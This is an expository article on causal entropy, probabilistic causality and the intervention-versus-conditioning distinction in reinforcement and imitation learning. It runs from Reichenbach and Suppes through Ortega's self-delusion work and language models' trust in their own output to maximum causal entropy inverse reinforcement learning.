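# Causal entropy and probabilistic causality as accounts of purposeful behaviour in reinforcement learning

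## Policies, entropy and what it means for an action to cause reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated animal or a program that plays a board game. With practice, its actions usually earn more reward, and they start to look purposeful. Some of them are purposeful, but others only happen to occur alongside the reward.

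Two ideas help tell these cases apart. Probabilistic causality, from the philosophy of science, concerns when one event makes another more likely rather than merely accompanying it. Causal entropy, from information theory, measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are to someone who knows only what the agent could have known when it acted.

### States, actions and rewards

An agent's situation is usually modelled as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward for each combination of state and action, and transition probabilities between states. At each step, the agent draws an action in its current state, collects a reward and moves to a new state. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle for a large population of agents,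 and it is the same for one. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. At a junction in a maze, a policy might turn left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. A policy is deterministic if it gives one action in each state probability 1.

In ordinary (or "forward") reinforcement learning, an agent looks for a policy that collects as much of a known reward as possible. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer looks for a reward function that would explain known behaviour. Inferring an agent's goal from what it does is therefore an inverse problem. It has no unique answer because, as Alkır and colleagues note, many reward functions can account for the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, since it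 makes every policy equally good.

### Entropy

Entropy is the average unpredictability of a random quantity. To compute it, take each possible outcome, find its surprise, which is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, and average the surprises, weighting each by how often the outcome occurs:

H = −Σ p ln p

For a fair coin, both outcomes have probability 0.5 and surprise 0.69, so the entropy is 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). A coin that lands heads with probability 0.8 is easier to predict. Heads has surprise 0.22 and tails 1.61, so the entropy is the weighted average, 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50 nats. A coin with two heads has entropy zero.

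The same sum gives the entropy of a policy. At the maze junction above, the agent's choice has an entropy of 0.50 nats. Conditional entropy is the unpredictability that remains, on average, once another quantity is known. For example, an agent's actions may look erratic until the observer learns which state the agent was in when it took each one.

Low entropy means regular behaviour, but regular behaviour isn't necessarily purposeful. If a robot arm turns left every time because a joint is jammed, its behaviour has zero entropy, but it isn't pursuing a goal.

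### Causes that raise probabilities

David Hume defined a cause as an object that its effect invariably follows. Smoking fails that test as a cause of lung cancer, since plenty of smokers never fall ill, and so does almost any action in an uncertain environment. Probabilistic theories set a lower bar, on which a cause only has to change the probability of its effect. The simplest version counts C as a cause of E whenever

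P(E given C) > P(E given not-C).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) lists two problems with defining a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. The first is that probability-raising is symmetric. If smoking raises the probability of cancer, then cancer also raises the probability that the patient smoked, so probability-raising alone doesn't show which is the cause. The second is that two effects of a common cause can raise each other's probability. A drop in a barometer's mercury raises the probability of a storm but doesn't cause it, because falling air pressure causes both. A factor like air pressure, which influences two things and so makes them correlated, is called a confounder.

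Hans Reichenbach's *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, contains the first fully developed attempt at a repair. It relies on the idea of screening off. An event B screens C off from E when P(E given C and B) = P(E given B), so learning C doesn't change the probability of E once B is known. Air pressure screens the barometer off from the storm. On the definition that the encyclopedia draws from Reichenbach, C causes E if C comes first, C raises the probability of E, and nothing earlier than C or simultaneous with it screens C off from E. The restriction on timing matters because the steps between a genuine cause and its effect often screen one off from the other.

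Patrick Suppes independently reached an equivalent definition in 1970, in terms that are still in use. *Conflicting Intuitions about Causality* (Suppes, 1984) restates them. A prima facie cause is an earlier event that raises the probability of a later one. In his example, from an old set of cholera figures, 749 of 818 people (0.916) escaped the disease, and of the 279 among them who were inoculated, 276 (0.989) escaped it. Inoculation is therefore a prima facie cause of escaping cholera. A prima facie cause is spurious if we can sort the earlier circumstances into mutually exclusive cases such that, within every case, it makes no difference to the probability of the later event. A genuine cause is a prima facie cause that isn't spurious.

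### Simpson's paradox and background conditions

These definitions protect against false causes but do less well with real causes that don't show up in the statistics. Cartwright (1979), in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies*, supposes that smoking causes heart disease, that exercise prevents it more strongly than smoking causes it, and that most smokers exercise. Smokers as a group may then have less heart disease than non-smokers, even though they have more of it both among people who exercise and among people who don't. When a trend in a whole population reverses within every subgroup, it is called Simpson's paradox.

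Cartwright's remedy is to say that C causes E if and only if C raises the probability of E in every situation where all the other causes of E are held fixed. This definition needs two restrictions. The first is that the effects of C itself must not be held fixed. If smoking causes cancer by leaving tar in the lungs, then smoking will seem harmless among people with equal amounts of tar. The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent may open a door and collect its reward three steps later. If we compare only episodes that pass through the same later states, opening the door will seem to have had no effect on the reward.

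The other restriction is that only causally relevant factors count. Cartwright's example is graduate admission at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men overall, but at about the same rate or a lower one in most departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Sorting by department helps to clear the university of discrimination, because applying to such a department can cause an applicant to be rejected. If the difference had vanished only when applicants were sorted by roller-skating skill, nobody would have accepted that as a defence, because skating skill doesn't affect admission.

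To know which factors to hold fixed, one must already know some causes, so the definition can't reduce causation to probability. Cartwright accepts this and argues that causal laws are indispensable anyway, since nothing else separates effective strategies from useless ones. Suppes was unconvinced because he doubted that anyone could know when a situation is causally uniform, or even that the notion is well defined. An analyst can always sort the data more finely and construct, after the fact, a category that makes any given cause look spurious. Suppes preferred to call a cause genuine only relative to a stated set of concepts.

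His worry is much less serious within an MDP. Apart from the action, the state by definition contains everything relevant to what happens next, so comparing actions in the same state is the comparison Cartwright wants. The problem returns when the observer sees only part of the state, as is normal when studying a real system.

Cartwright's rule requires a cause to raise the probability of its effect in every situation. John Dupré imagined a rare gene that makes smoking protective. Under the rule, discovering such a gene would mean that smoking doesn't cause cancer, which seems absurd, so Dupré proposed averaging over situations according to how common they are. Ellery Eells kept the strict rule and called smoking a "mixed" cause in the population as a whole. Most actions that interest an agent are mixed causes in Eells's sense. Braking helps at a red light but hurts on a motorway, so a good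 policy brakes only in the states where it helps.

### Causes that lower probabilities

An objection that is harder to answer is that a cause need not raise the probability of its effect. In an example due to Deborah Rosen, a golfer's ball strikes a branch and drops into the hole. Hitting a branch makes a good score less likely, yet hitting this one caused the ball to go in. Rosen answered by describing the event in more detail, because a ball that hits the branch at exactly that angle and speed is very likely to go in. Suppes partly agreed, but observed that nobody could give such a description before the shot.

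Wesley Salmon, in *Probabilistic Causality*, described a case in which there are no finer details to find. An excited atom at its fourth energy level drops to the third level with probability 3/4 or to the second with probability 1/4. It then drops to the first level with probability 3/4 from the third level, or 1/4 from the second. Its overall probability of reaching the first level is therefore 9/16 + 1/16 = 10/16. Reaching the second level lowers that probability to 1/4, yet when an atom does go from the fourth to the second to the first, Salmon regards the sequence as a causal chain. He held that continuous physical processes carry causal influence, and that probabilities among separate events are not enough to capture it. Suppes replied that the sequence is not causal.

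Much of the disagreement eases once we distinguish general causation, which concerns what a type of event tends to do, from actual causation, which concerns what produced a particular outcome. An agent in place of the atom might choose a route that succeeds a quarter of the time over one that succeeds three quarters of the time. If it gets lucky, the worse route did lead to this reward, but choosing it was still a poor policy. Since a policy is a general rule, general causation is the relevant kind for judging whether it serves a goal, and the probability-raising idea holds up better there.

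An action can raise the probability of an outcome through one pathway and lower it through another. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* discusses Germund Hesslow's example of contraceptive pills, which can cause thrombosis but also prevent pregnancy. Because pregnancy is a stronger cause of thrombosis, the pill lowers the overall risk for many women, but it raises the risk among women who are alike in whether they become pregnant. Which effect matters depends on whether the question is about the total effect or a single pathway.

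### Observing an action and setting it

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others distinguish seeing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value, which Pearl writes as do(x). An intervention overrides whatever normally determines the variable and leaves the rest of the system alone. Seeing the mercury fall in a barometer is good evidence of a storm, but forcing it down with a pump gives no information about the weather. On this approach, an action promotes reward when P(reward given do(action)) is higher than the probability of reward if the agent were made to do something else.

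A small example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a context is good or bad with equal probability, and an observer studying the agent cannot see which. The agent takes action a with probability 0.9 in the good context and 0.1 in the bad one. It receives a reward with probability 0.8 in the good context and 0.2 in the bad one, whatever it does. The observer has only a long record of the agent's actions and rewards.

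When the record shows action a, the context was good nine times in ten. So

P(reward given a) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(reward given not-a) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26.

In the observed data, reward is nearly three times as likely when the agent takes action a as when it doesn't. If we force the agent to take a regardless of context, the action no longer gives any information about the context. The context is still good half the time, so the chance of reward is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. The chance is also 0.5 if we force the agent not to take a, so the action has no effect on the chance of reward.

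The older theories agree, provided that they take the context into account. Action a is a prima facie cause of reward, but a spurious one, because the context screens it off. In the good context, the chance of reward is 0.8 with or without the action. Cartwright's formula for an effective strategy, which averages over background conditions weighted by their frequency, also gives 0.5 on both sides.

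The example becomes a case of Simpson's paradox if we change only the effect of action a, so that taking it lowers the chance of reward by 0.1 in either context.

| | Reward after a | Reward after not-a |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless action, observed | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Harmless action, set from outside | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harmful action, observed | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Harmful action, set from outside | 0.40 | 0.50 |

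An observer who trusted the record would recommend the harmful action.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal modelling of Pearl's kind has largely replaced the probability-raising theories, mainly because those theories produced no new computational tools or methods for detecting causes. Causal modelling doesn't reduce causation to probability either, as Reichenbach and Suppes had hoped to do. Working out the effect of an intervention from recorded data requires a causal model of the system. The alternative is to run the experiment, which is often easier in reinforcement learning than in epidemiology. If an agent sometimes picks its action by coin toss, the context doesn't influence those choices, and over those tosses the 0.74 and the 0.26 both approach 0.5.

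### Purposeful and incidental behaviour

An action can cause reward without being done for the sake of reward. A sprinkler on a faulty timer makes the grass greener even though it comes on at odd hours, whatever the weather. An action can also fail to bring about the reward it was done for, as when a gardener waters a lawn that is past saving. A theory of purpose therefore needs a theory of what causes reward, but it needs more than that.

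Everitt, Hammond and colleagues, of the Causal Incentives Working Group, define a goal-directed system as one whose goals cause its behaviour. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, from the same group, illustrate this with Mr Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If his lawn were replaced with a variety that needs little water, he would probably water less. The first causal link in this example runs from the watering to the grass. The second, which the faulty timer lacks, runs from the way the grass responds to water back to Mr Jones's watering habits.

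Testing for the second link directly requires changing the environment and giving the agent a chance to adapt, which isn't always possible. A weaker test uses only the agent's behaviour. Under this test, behaviour is purposeful if assuming a stated goal predicts it better than chance, and incidental if the stated goal doesn't help to predict it, however regular it is.

The agent in the first version of the example, where action a is harmless, shows why the last clause is needed. Given the context, its choices have an entropy of only 0.33 nats, less than half that of a coin toss. But if its goal were reward, it would have no reason to prefer either action in either context. The hypothesis therefore predicts fifty-fifty, the same as chance, so the behaviour is incidental to reward. It may not be incidental to other goals. An agent whose goal was to report the context, with one action for good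 and the other for bad, would behave the same way. Purpose on this definition is always relative to a stated goal, and a goal can predict an action only where the available actions differ in how well they promote it. That difference has to be causal. If the test used the figures 0.74 and 0.26, it would predict action a in every context, even though a has no effect on reward.

### What "causal" means in causal entropy

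The word "causal" has different senses in causal entropy and probabilistic causality, and causal entropy does not measure how much an action raises the probability of something. The two theories developed separately. Reichenbach came to causation from the physics of time, and Suppes from the structure of scientific theories. Causal entropy comes from work on communication between sequences of signals, which *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) traces to Hans Marko, James Massey and Gerhard Kramer. Brian Ziebart proposed causal entropy for inverse reinforcement learning in 2010.

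In that tradition, "causal" refers to the order in which information arrives. An action may depend on what has already happened but not on the future. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) contrasts causal entropy with ordinary conditional entropy, which takes the whole sequence of states as known, including later ones.

For example, an agent bets on heads or tails at random, a fair coin lands, and the next state records how the coin fell and whether the bet won. The bet can be deduced from that state, so its ordinary conditional entropy is zero. Its causal entropy is 0.69 nats, because causal entropy conditions only on what was known when the agent placed the bet, before the coin landed. Neither bet improves the agent's chance of winning, and the causal entropy would be the same if one of them did.

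Even people who mean the same thing by "causal entropy" define it slightly differently. In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), each element depends only on strictly earlier ones, while the usual definition in reinforcement learning also lets an action depend on the current state. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives later steps less weight, and Alkır and colleagues take an average per step.

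Other quantities go by the name too, and they measure different things:

- Causal entropy proper is the summed entropy of an agent's actions, each conditioned only on the states and actions up to that moment.
- Interventional entropy is the uncertainty left about an outcome after someone sets a variable from outside. The researchers who use it also call it causal entropy, and here "causal" does have Pearl's meaning.
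- Path entropy, or causal path entropy, is the entropy of the possible future trajectories from a state. It describes how many ways things could still go, and no reward enters into it.

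## Why an agent's own actions are not evidence about its situation

In the earlier example of a hidden context, an observer drew the wrong conclusion from the figures 0.74 and 0.26. An agent can make the same mistake about itself when it learns by watching an expert who knows more than it does and then starts choosing its own actions.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the mistake with the prize-or-frog problem. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records leave out what the expert knew beforehand.

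This model predicts the expert as well as any model could. It gives each box a probability of 0.5. Once the expert chooses box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right. The problem arises when the model has to choose a box itself.

### Two ways to treat the same choice

With nothing to go on, the model samples from its own forecast, which amounts to tossing a coin. Suppose it chooses box 1. If it conditions on this choice, as it did on the expert's, Bayes' rule gives

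P(prize in box 1 given box 1 chosen) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The expert chooses box 1 with probability 1 when the prize is there and probability 0 when it isn't. The same calculation for box 2 also gives 1, so the model predicts a prize whichever box it picks. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion.

Now treat the choice as an intervention. A coin toss settled it, so the model was equally likely to choose box 1 wherever the prize was. Call that probability q:

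P(prize in box 1 given do(box 1 chosen)) = (q × 0.5) / (q × 0.5 + q × 0.5) = 0.5.

The q cancels, so the choice does not change the model's beliefs about the boxes. Averaged over the two arrangements, the chance of a prize is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the true success rate.

The treatments also differ in what the model can learn next. If it treats its action as an intervention and then finds a frog, it can conclude that the prize is in the other box. If it conditions on the action instead, it has already given the frog a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. On this view, an agent learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

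The right treatment depends on the causal order. If someone puts the prize into whichever box the player chooses, the choice determines where the prize is, and certainty is justified. The expert's records would look the same under either causal order, so the model cannot infer the order from such data, however much it has.

### When the treatments agree

If the model observes where the prize is before choosing, conditioning on its choice and intervening on it give the same answer, because the choice adds no information about the prize's location. The same holds whenever the state already shows which task the agent faces, as it does in a Markov decision process with a fully visible state. Many practical problems come close, since a camera image often shows the task.

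This partly answers an objection that Ortega and Braun (2010) raise to their own account in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, which is that almost every adaptive control method treats actions as ordinary conditions, and those methods work. They reply that the designers of these methods choose a policy before the interaction begins. The distinction between actions and ordinary conditions matters when the agent is unsure which policy to follow and works this out while acting, because its actions then look like evidence about which policy is right.

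### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun turned the distinction into a general recipe for acting in an unknown environment. The designer lists the possible environments, attaches to each a policy that suits it, and gives each pair a prior probability. At every step, the agent draws one pair at random according to its current probabilities and takes an action from that pair's policy. It then sees the result and reweights every pair by how well it predicted that result. After t steps, the weight of pair m is proportional to

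P(m) × P(o₁ given m, a₁) × … × P(oₜ given m, everything earlier, aₜ),

where the a's are actions and the o's are observations. An ordinary Bayesian mixture would also multiply by the probability that m's policy gave to each action. The Bayesian control rule leaves those factors out, so observations update beliefs and actions don't.

This procedure is a form of Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. On a slot machine with several levers, the agent draws a plausible payout rate for each lever, based on that lever's wins and losses so far, and pulls the lever with the highest draw. The draws for a rarely pulled lever vary widely, so that lever sometimes has the highest draw and is tried again. As results come in, the draws vary less and the agent explores less.

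Thompson sampling is usually used as a heuristic, but Ortega and Braun derived it. They looked for the agent whose behaviour is, on average, closest to that of an agent built for the true environment. They measured closeness by relative entropy, the average number of extra bits needed to encode a sequence with the wrong probabilities. Which agent minimises this measure depends on the causal assumption. Treating past actions as evidence gives the ordinary mixture, while treating them as interventions gives the Bayesian control rule as the unique minimum.

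They also proved that, with probability 1, the agent's action probabilities converge to those of the policy built for the true environment. The proof needs several assumptions:

- The list of pairs is finite and includes the true environment.
- The evidence for or against each pair stays within a fixed band around its average, however the agent divides its time among the policies ("bounded variation").
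- If two pairs make the same predictions for as long as the agent follows the right policy for one of them, they recommend the same actions ("consistency").

Ortega and Braun call these conditions mild, but bounded variation is stronger than it sounds. It roughly requires that no early accident permanently change what the agent can find out.

The theorem also gives no guarantee about speed, and one of the paper's examples shows how slow the rule can be. In one environment, only k presses of button A in a row earn a reward, and any press of B sends the agent back to the start. In a second environment, the buttons swap roles. A planner would press A k times and, if nothing happened, switch to B. An agent following the Bayesian control rule has no evidence about which environment it is in until the first reward, so it picks a button at random on every press and needs about 2ᵏ presses. For k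 = 20, that is about a million presses, compared with at most 40 for the planner.

The rule does well on ordinary bandit problems. Ortega and Braun tested it on a ten-lever machine, averaging the results of 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. It started more slowly than Gittins indices, a strong method that took hours to compute in advance, but performed equally well by the end. A simpler method, which pulled the best-looking lever but occasionally tried one at random, levelled off at choosing the best lever about 60% of the time. This is good evidence for Thompson sampling, but the experiment didn't test the causal claim because none of the competing methods treated its own actions as evidence.

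### The five-armed bandit

Ortega and colleagues later made that comparison on a slot machine with five arms. The best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with 0.25. A noisy expert, who knows which arm is best, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. An imitator that doesn't know the best arm then plays for twenty rounds. The researchers show three runs for each treatment, with the best arm labelled 1.

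| Treatment of past actions | Arm pulled most | Pulls of the best arm | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, run 1 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Conditioning, run 2 | 1 | 17 | 15 |
| Conditioning, run 3 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Intervening, run 1 | 1 | 14 | 12 |
| Intervening, run 2 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Intervening, run 3 | 1 | 12 | 10 |

Three runs per treatment are too few to show much. Four of the six runs settled on the best arm, and if the treatment made no difference, there would still be a one in five chance that all three intervention runs were among those four. The total rewards are also close, at 27 against 32, and the most successful run was a conditioning run.

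The runs also fit the stated settings badly. Even an imitator that was certain of the best arm would pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert does. In the first conditioning run, the imitator pulled arm 3 eighteen times in a row, which has a probability of at most 0.6¹⁸, or about 1 in 10,000. The demonstration may have used an expert that pulls the best arm more often than the one described.

An imitator that treats its own actions as evidence can become more confident in an arm after losing on it. Suppose the imitator initially gives arm 3 a probability of 0.2 of being the best, pulls it first and wins nothing. If it treats the pull as an intervention, the probability falls to 0.08. If it conditions on the pull, the probability rises to 0.33, because the expert is six times as likely to pull an arm if it is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely on an inferior arm. When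 the imitator conditions on its pulls, each losing pull doubles the odds of the chosen arm against any other, and each winning pull multiplies them by 18.

An agent like this can look purposeful because, once it has settled on arm 3, its pulls are exactly as regular as those of an agent that has settled on the best arm. The entropy is 1.23 nats per pull in both cases. However, this agent becomes more committed with every failure, whereas Mr Jones would water less if his grass stopped responding.

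### Ortega's model of probabilistic causality

The do-operator usually works on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it influences. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (Ortega, 2014) proposes a more general model based on probability trees. A tree starts at a root and branches into the possible outcomes of each event, so each path from the root to a leaf is one complete history. On any path, events nearer the root come causally before those farther from it.

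Ortega defines this structure with eight axioms. Four describe the tree:

- The root contains every possible history.
- Any two nodes are either nested, one inside the other, or have no history in common.
- The branches leave no gaps. If one node lies inside another, further nodes make up the rest of the larger one.
- Every branch has a starting point and an end point.

The other four govern the probabilities:

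- Given any node, everything before it on its path is certain.
- Given any node, nodes on other branches are impossible.
- The probabilities of the branches leaving a node add up to 1.
- Probabilities multiply along a path.

Observing an event in this model removes every history that conflicts with it and rescales all the others together. This can change probabilities anywhere in the tree, including those of earlier events. Bringing an event about changes only the nodes where one branch still allows the event and another rules it out. At each of those nodes, it removes the branches that rule the event out and rescales only the ones that remain there. Probabilities higher up the tree stay the same, so an action gives no information about its own past.

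A tree extends the do-operator to an agent that doesn't yet know the causal order. Suppose the agent can't tell whether the weather controls a barometer or the barometer controls the weather, and gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. The reading matches the weather three times in four on either hypothesis, so watching them will never settle the question. A tree can represent both hypotheses by making the choice between them its first branching, whereas the arrow in a single causal graph has to point one way or the other.

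Now the agent sets the reading itself, and the weather fails to match. If the weather controls the barometer, forcing the reading has no effect on the weather, and a mismatch has probability 1/2. If the barometer controls the weather, a mismatch has probability 1/4. The probability that the weather is in control rises to

(1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4) = 2/3.

If the agent had observed the same mismatch without choosing the reading itself, the probability would have stayed at 1/2. The agent learned nothing from its own choice of reading, but making that choice allowed it to learn from the weather.

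Interventions in a tree can also target any event, not just the value of one variable. Genewein, McGrath and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees*, wrote algorithms for finite trees and point out that bringing about one event may mean setting different variables in different branches. The plan "get home dry", for example, calls for an umbrella on some days and nothing on others. A tree is less compact than the equivalent graph, where one exists.

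In Ortega's model of "probabilistic causality", the causal order is an input, and several trees can fit the same probabilities. Despite the name, the model doesn't define a cause as something that raises a probability. Ortega leaves open how an agent should decide which events count as its own actions. The answer may be obvious for a robot arm, but less so for a system whose inputs and outputs are both text.

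### Language models and their own output

A language model learns to predict text by people who knew things the text doesn't state. It generates text by sampling a word, adding it to the context and predicting the next one. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". When a person names the author, that is good evidence that they knew who wrote the paper. Once "Maxwell" is in the context, the model may treat its own guess as the same kind of evidence and build on it in later sentences.

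Ortega and colleagues propose that the model's own words should still shape how the text continues, but should not be used as evidence about hidden facts. A network that maps the preceding words straight to the next one has no separate step for inferring those facts, so the correction has to come from training. In their method, "counterfactual teaching", the model samples an action and continues from it. An expert then reveals what they would have done at that point, and the training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability.

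The method needs an expert on hand rather than a fixed set of recordings, because once the model departs from what the expert did, a recording no longer shows what would have happened next. Later work has tried to avoid this requirement. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) describes a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that learned from pairs of demonstrations on a frozen lake. Each pair shared an unsafe patch of ice, whose location was always available to the experts but available to the model only half the time. If one demonstration helps to predict the other, the experts must have information that the model lacks. Using this signal, the model avoided crossing when it lacked the patch's location, while plain imitation would have crossed at random. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) extends imitation learning to hidden variables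 that change over time and that the expert only partly knows.

Douglas and colleagues tested a remedy that needs no expert. They trained a small transformer on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game, and the other five had random settings that only the experts knew. The model learned to expect success after its own guesses, as if it had known the code. The researchers then trained it further on its own games, with failures marked as such. The gap between its forecasts of success and the truth fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure, but its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%.

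This is consistent with a warning from Ortega and colleagues that retraining a model on its own text will only confirm its delusions. The padlock games included outside feedback on whether the lock had opened, which text that a model adds to the web usually lacks.

More recent experiments on full-scale language models are less directly relevant to the theory. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors. Models were less accurate at turn 100 when that share was higher, and this was true even of models with more than 200 billion parameters. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

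Self-delusion would explain the result. If earlier answers count as evidence about who is writing, a transcript full of mistakes points to a careless writer, who will make more. But a general tendency to continue patterns would produce the same result, whoever had written the answers. A direct test, which Sinha and colleagues didn't run, would present identical text to a model once as its own output and once as someone else's, and check whether its inferences about the hidden facts differed.

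*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports an experiment that interrupted models partway through their reasoning about a move on a grid and added one sentence, in the model's own voice, saying that a second look showed another move to be correct. The main analysis covered 201 cases. The sentence switched the model's preference every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 0.95 or above. Comparison with a neutral sentence indicated that the switches were due to the sentence's content and not to the extra text.

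The added sentence contained no new information about the grid, so the model appears to have treated its own words as evidence. Some of that trust is reasonable, because a reasoning model stores intermediate results in its text, and if it really had checked the grid again, it should act on what it found. But the guess of "Maxwell" was not based on any such work.

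## Predicting goal-seeking behaviour with maximum causal entropy

In the prize-or-frog problem, the model wrongly treated its own choice as evidence about the past. An observer who predicts another agent's choices can make the opposite mistake of letting those choices depend on chance events that haven't happened yet. The maximum causal entropy method of prediction avoids this. The observer assumes that the agent cares about certain measurable things, such as travel time or the cost of a repair, and infers from its behaviour how much it cares about each.

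### Conditioning only on the past

The mathematics comes from communication engineering. Mutual information, the usual measure of how much two signals reveal about each other, is symmetric, so it can't show which signal influences the other. In 1990, James Massey described directed information, which measures how much the past and present of one signal help predict the present of the other. Gerhard Kramer's 1998 thesis contains a corresponding kind of conditional probability.

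Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, applied these ideas to an agent that passes through states S₁ to S_T and takes actions A₁ to A_T. The probability of the actions, causally conditioned on the states, is a product with one factor per step:

P(A‖S) = P(A₁ given S₁) × P(A₂ given S₁, S₂, A₁) × … × P(A_T given S₁…S_T, A₁…A_T₋₁).

Causal entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of this product, which comes to a sum of ordinary entropies:

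H(A‖S) = Σₜ H(Aₜ given S₁…Sₜ, A₁…Aₜ₋₁).

Ordinary conditional entropy conditions every term on the whole sequence S₁…S_T. It is never larger than causal entropy, because extra information cannot increase uncertainty on average.

Any joint distribution of states and actions splits into two parts:

P(A, S) = P(A‖S) × P(S‖A).

The factor P(A‖S) is the agent's policy, and P(S‖A) is the environment, a product of the probabilities of each state given the earlier states and actions. In the earlier example of a bet on a fair coin, the bet and the coin each contribute 0.69 nats, for a total of 1.39, but the agent controls only the bet. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns against maximising the total entropy, because that favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. Ziebart and colleagues therefore take the environment as given and maximise only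 the entropy of the policy.

### From observed averages to a policy

The observer first chooses features, which are numbers that describe each step. For a driver, they might be the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, θ·f(s, a), with unknown weights θ.

Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if the reward is a weighted sum of these features, two policies with the same average features earn the same average reward, whatever the weights are. An imitator that matches the agent's averages therefore does as well as the agent, even without knowing what the agent wants. But many policies usually match those averages. If the agent makes mistakes, there may also be no single policy that matches them and is optimal for some informative set of weights.

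Ziebart and colleagues choose among the matching policies using a principle Edwin Jaynes proposed in 1957, which is to pick the distribution that adds the fewest assumptions to the known facts. They maximise H(A‖S) while requiring the policy's expected features to equal the observed averages.

The standard technique for such problems attaches a price to each constraint. The observer then maximises

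H(A‖S) + θ·(expected features − observed features).

At this stage θ is only a list of prices for failing to match, but the prices turn out to work as reward weights. A single decision shows why. Write p(a) for the probability of action a, and maximise −Σ p(a) ln p(a) + Σ p(a) θ·f(a), with the probabilities adding up to 1. Differentiating with respect to p(a) gives

−ln p(a) − 1 + θ·f(a) = the same constant for every action,

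so p(a) is proportional to exp(θ·f(a)). An action with a higher reward is exponentially more likely.

With more than one step, an action also affects later rewards and how much later choices can vary. The solution accounts for both with a recursion that runs backwards from the last step:

Q(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ given s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ exp Q(s, a)

P(a given s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

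The sum in the first line runs over next states s′, and the one in the second over actions. At the last step there is no future, so Q is the reward. Richard Bellman's equation for optimal behaviour is the same except that V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The logarithm of summed exponentials is a "soft" maximum. It is close to the largest value when one action is much better than the rest, and exceeds it when several are about equally good. Running this recursion is called soft value iteration.

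A policy of this form is soft-optimal. In general, it has a rationality parameter β, which multiplies Q inside the exponential. At β = 0 the agent chooses uniformly at random, and as β grows it approaches always choosing the best action. Ziebart and colleagues don't need a separate β, because doubling all the reward weights has the same effect as doubling β. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones.

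At the maze junction from earlier, the agent turns left with probability 0.8. If the only feature is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, the policy matches this probability when exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1) = 0.8, which gives θ = ln 4 = 1.39. The soft value of the junction is then ln(4 + 1) = 1.61, which equals the expected reward, 0.8 × 1.39 = 1.11, plus the entropy of the choice, 0.50. In longer problems, the soft value of a state is also the sum of the expected reward and the causal entropy from that state on.

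### Fitting the weights

In a larger problem the observer finds the weights by repeated adjustment:

1. Start with any weights and run the recursion backwards to get a policy.
2. Run the policy forwards from the starting states, working out how often each combination of state and action occurs.
3. Add up the features that this policy would produce.
4. Raise the weight of any feature that the agent produced more of than the policy did, and lower the weight of any that it produced less of. Then repeat.

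Each adjustment is proportional to the gap, which is the gradient of the objective. At the junction, a weight of 0 predicts left turns half the time, so the gap is 0.3. Raising the weight to 0.3 brings the prediction to 0.57, and another step brings it to 0.63. The weight settles at 1.39.

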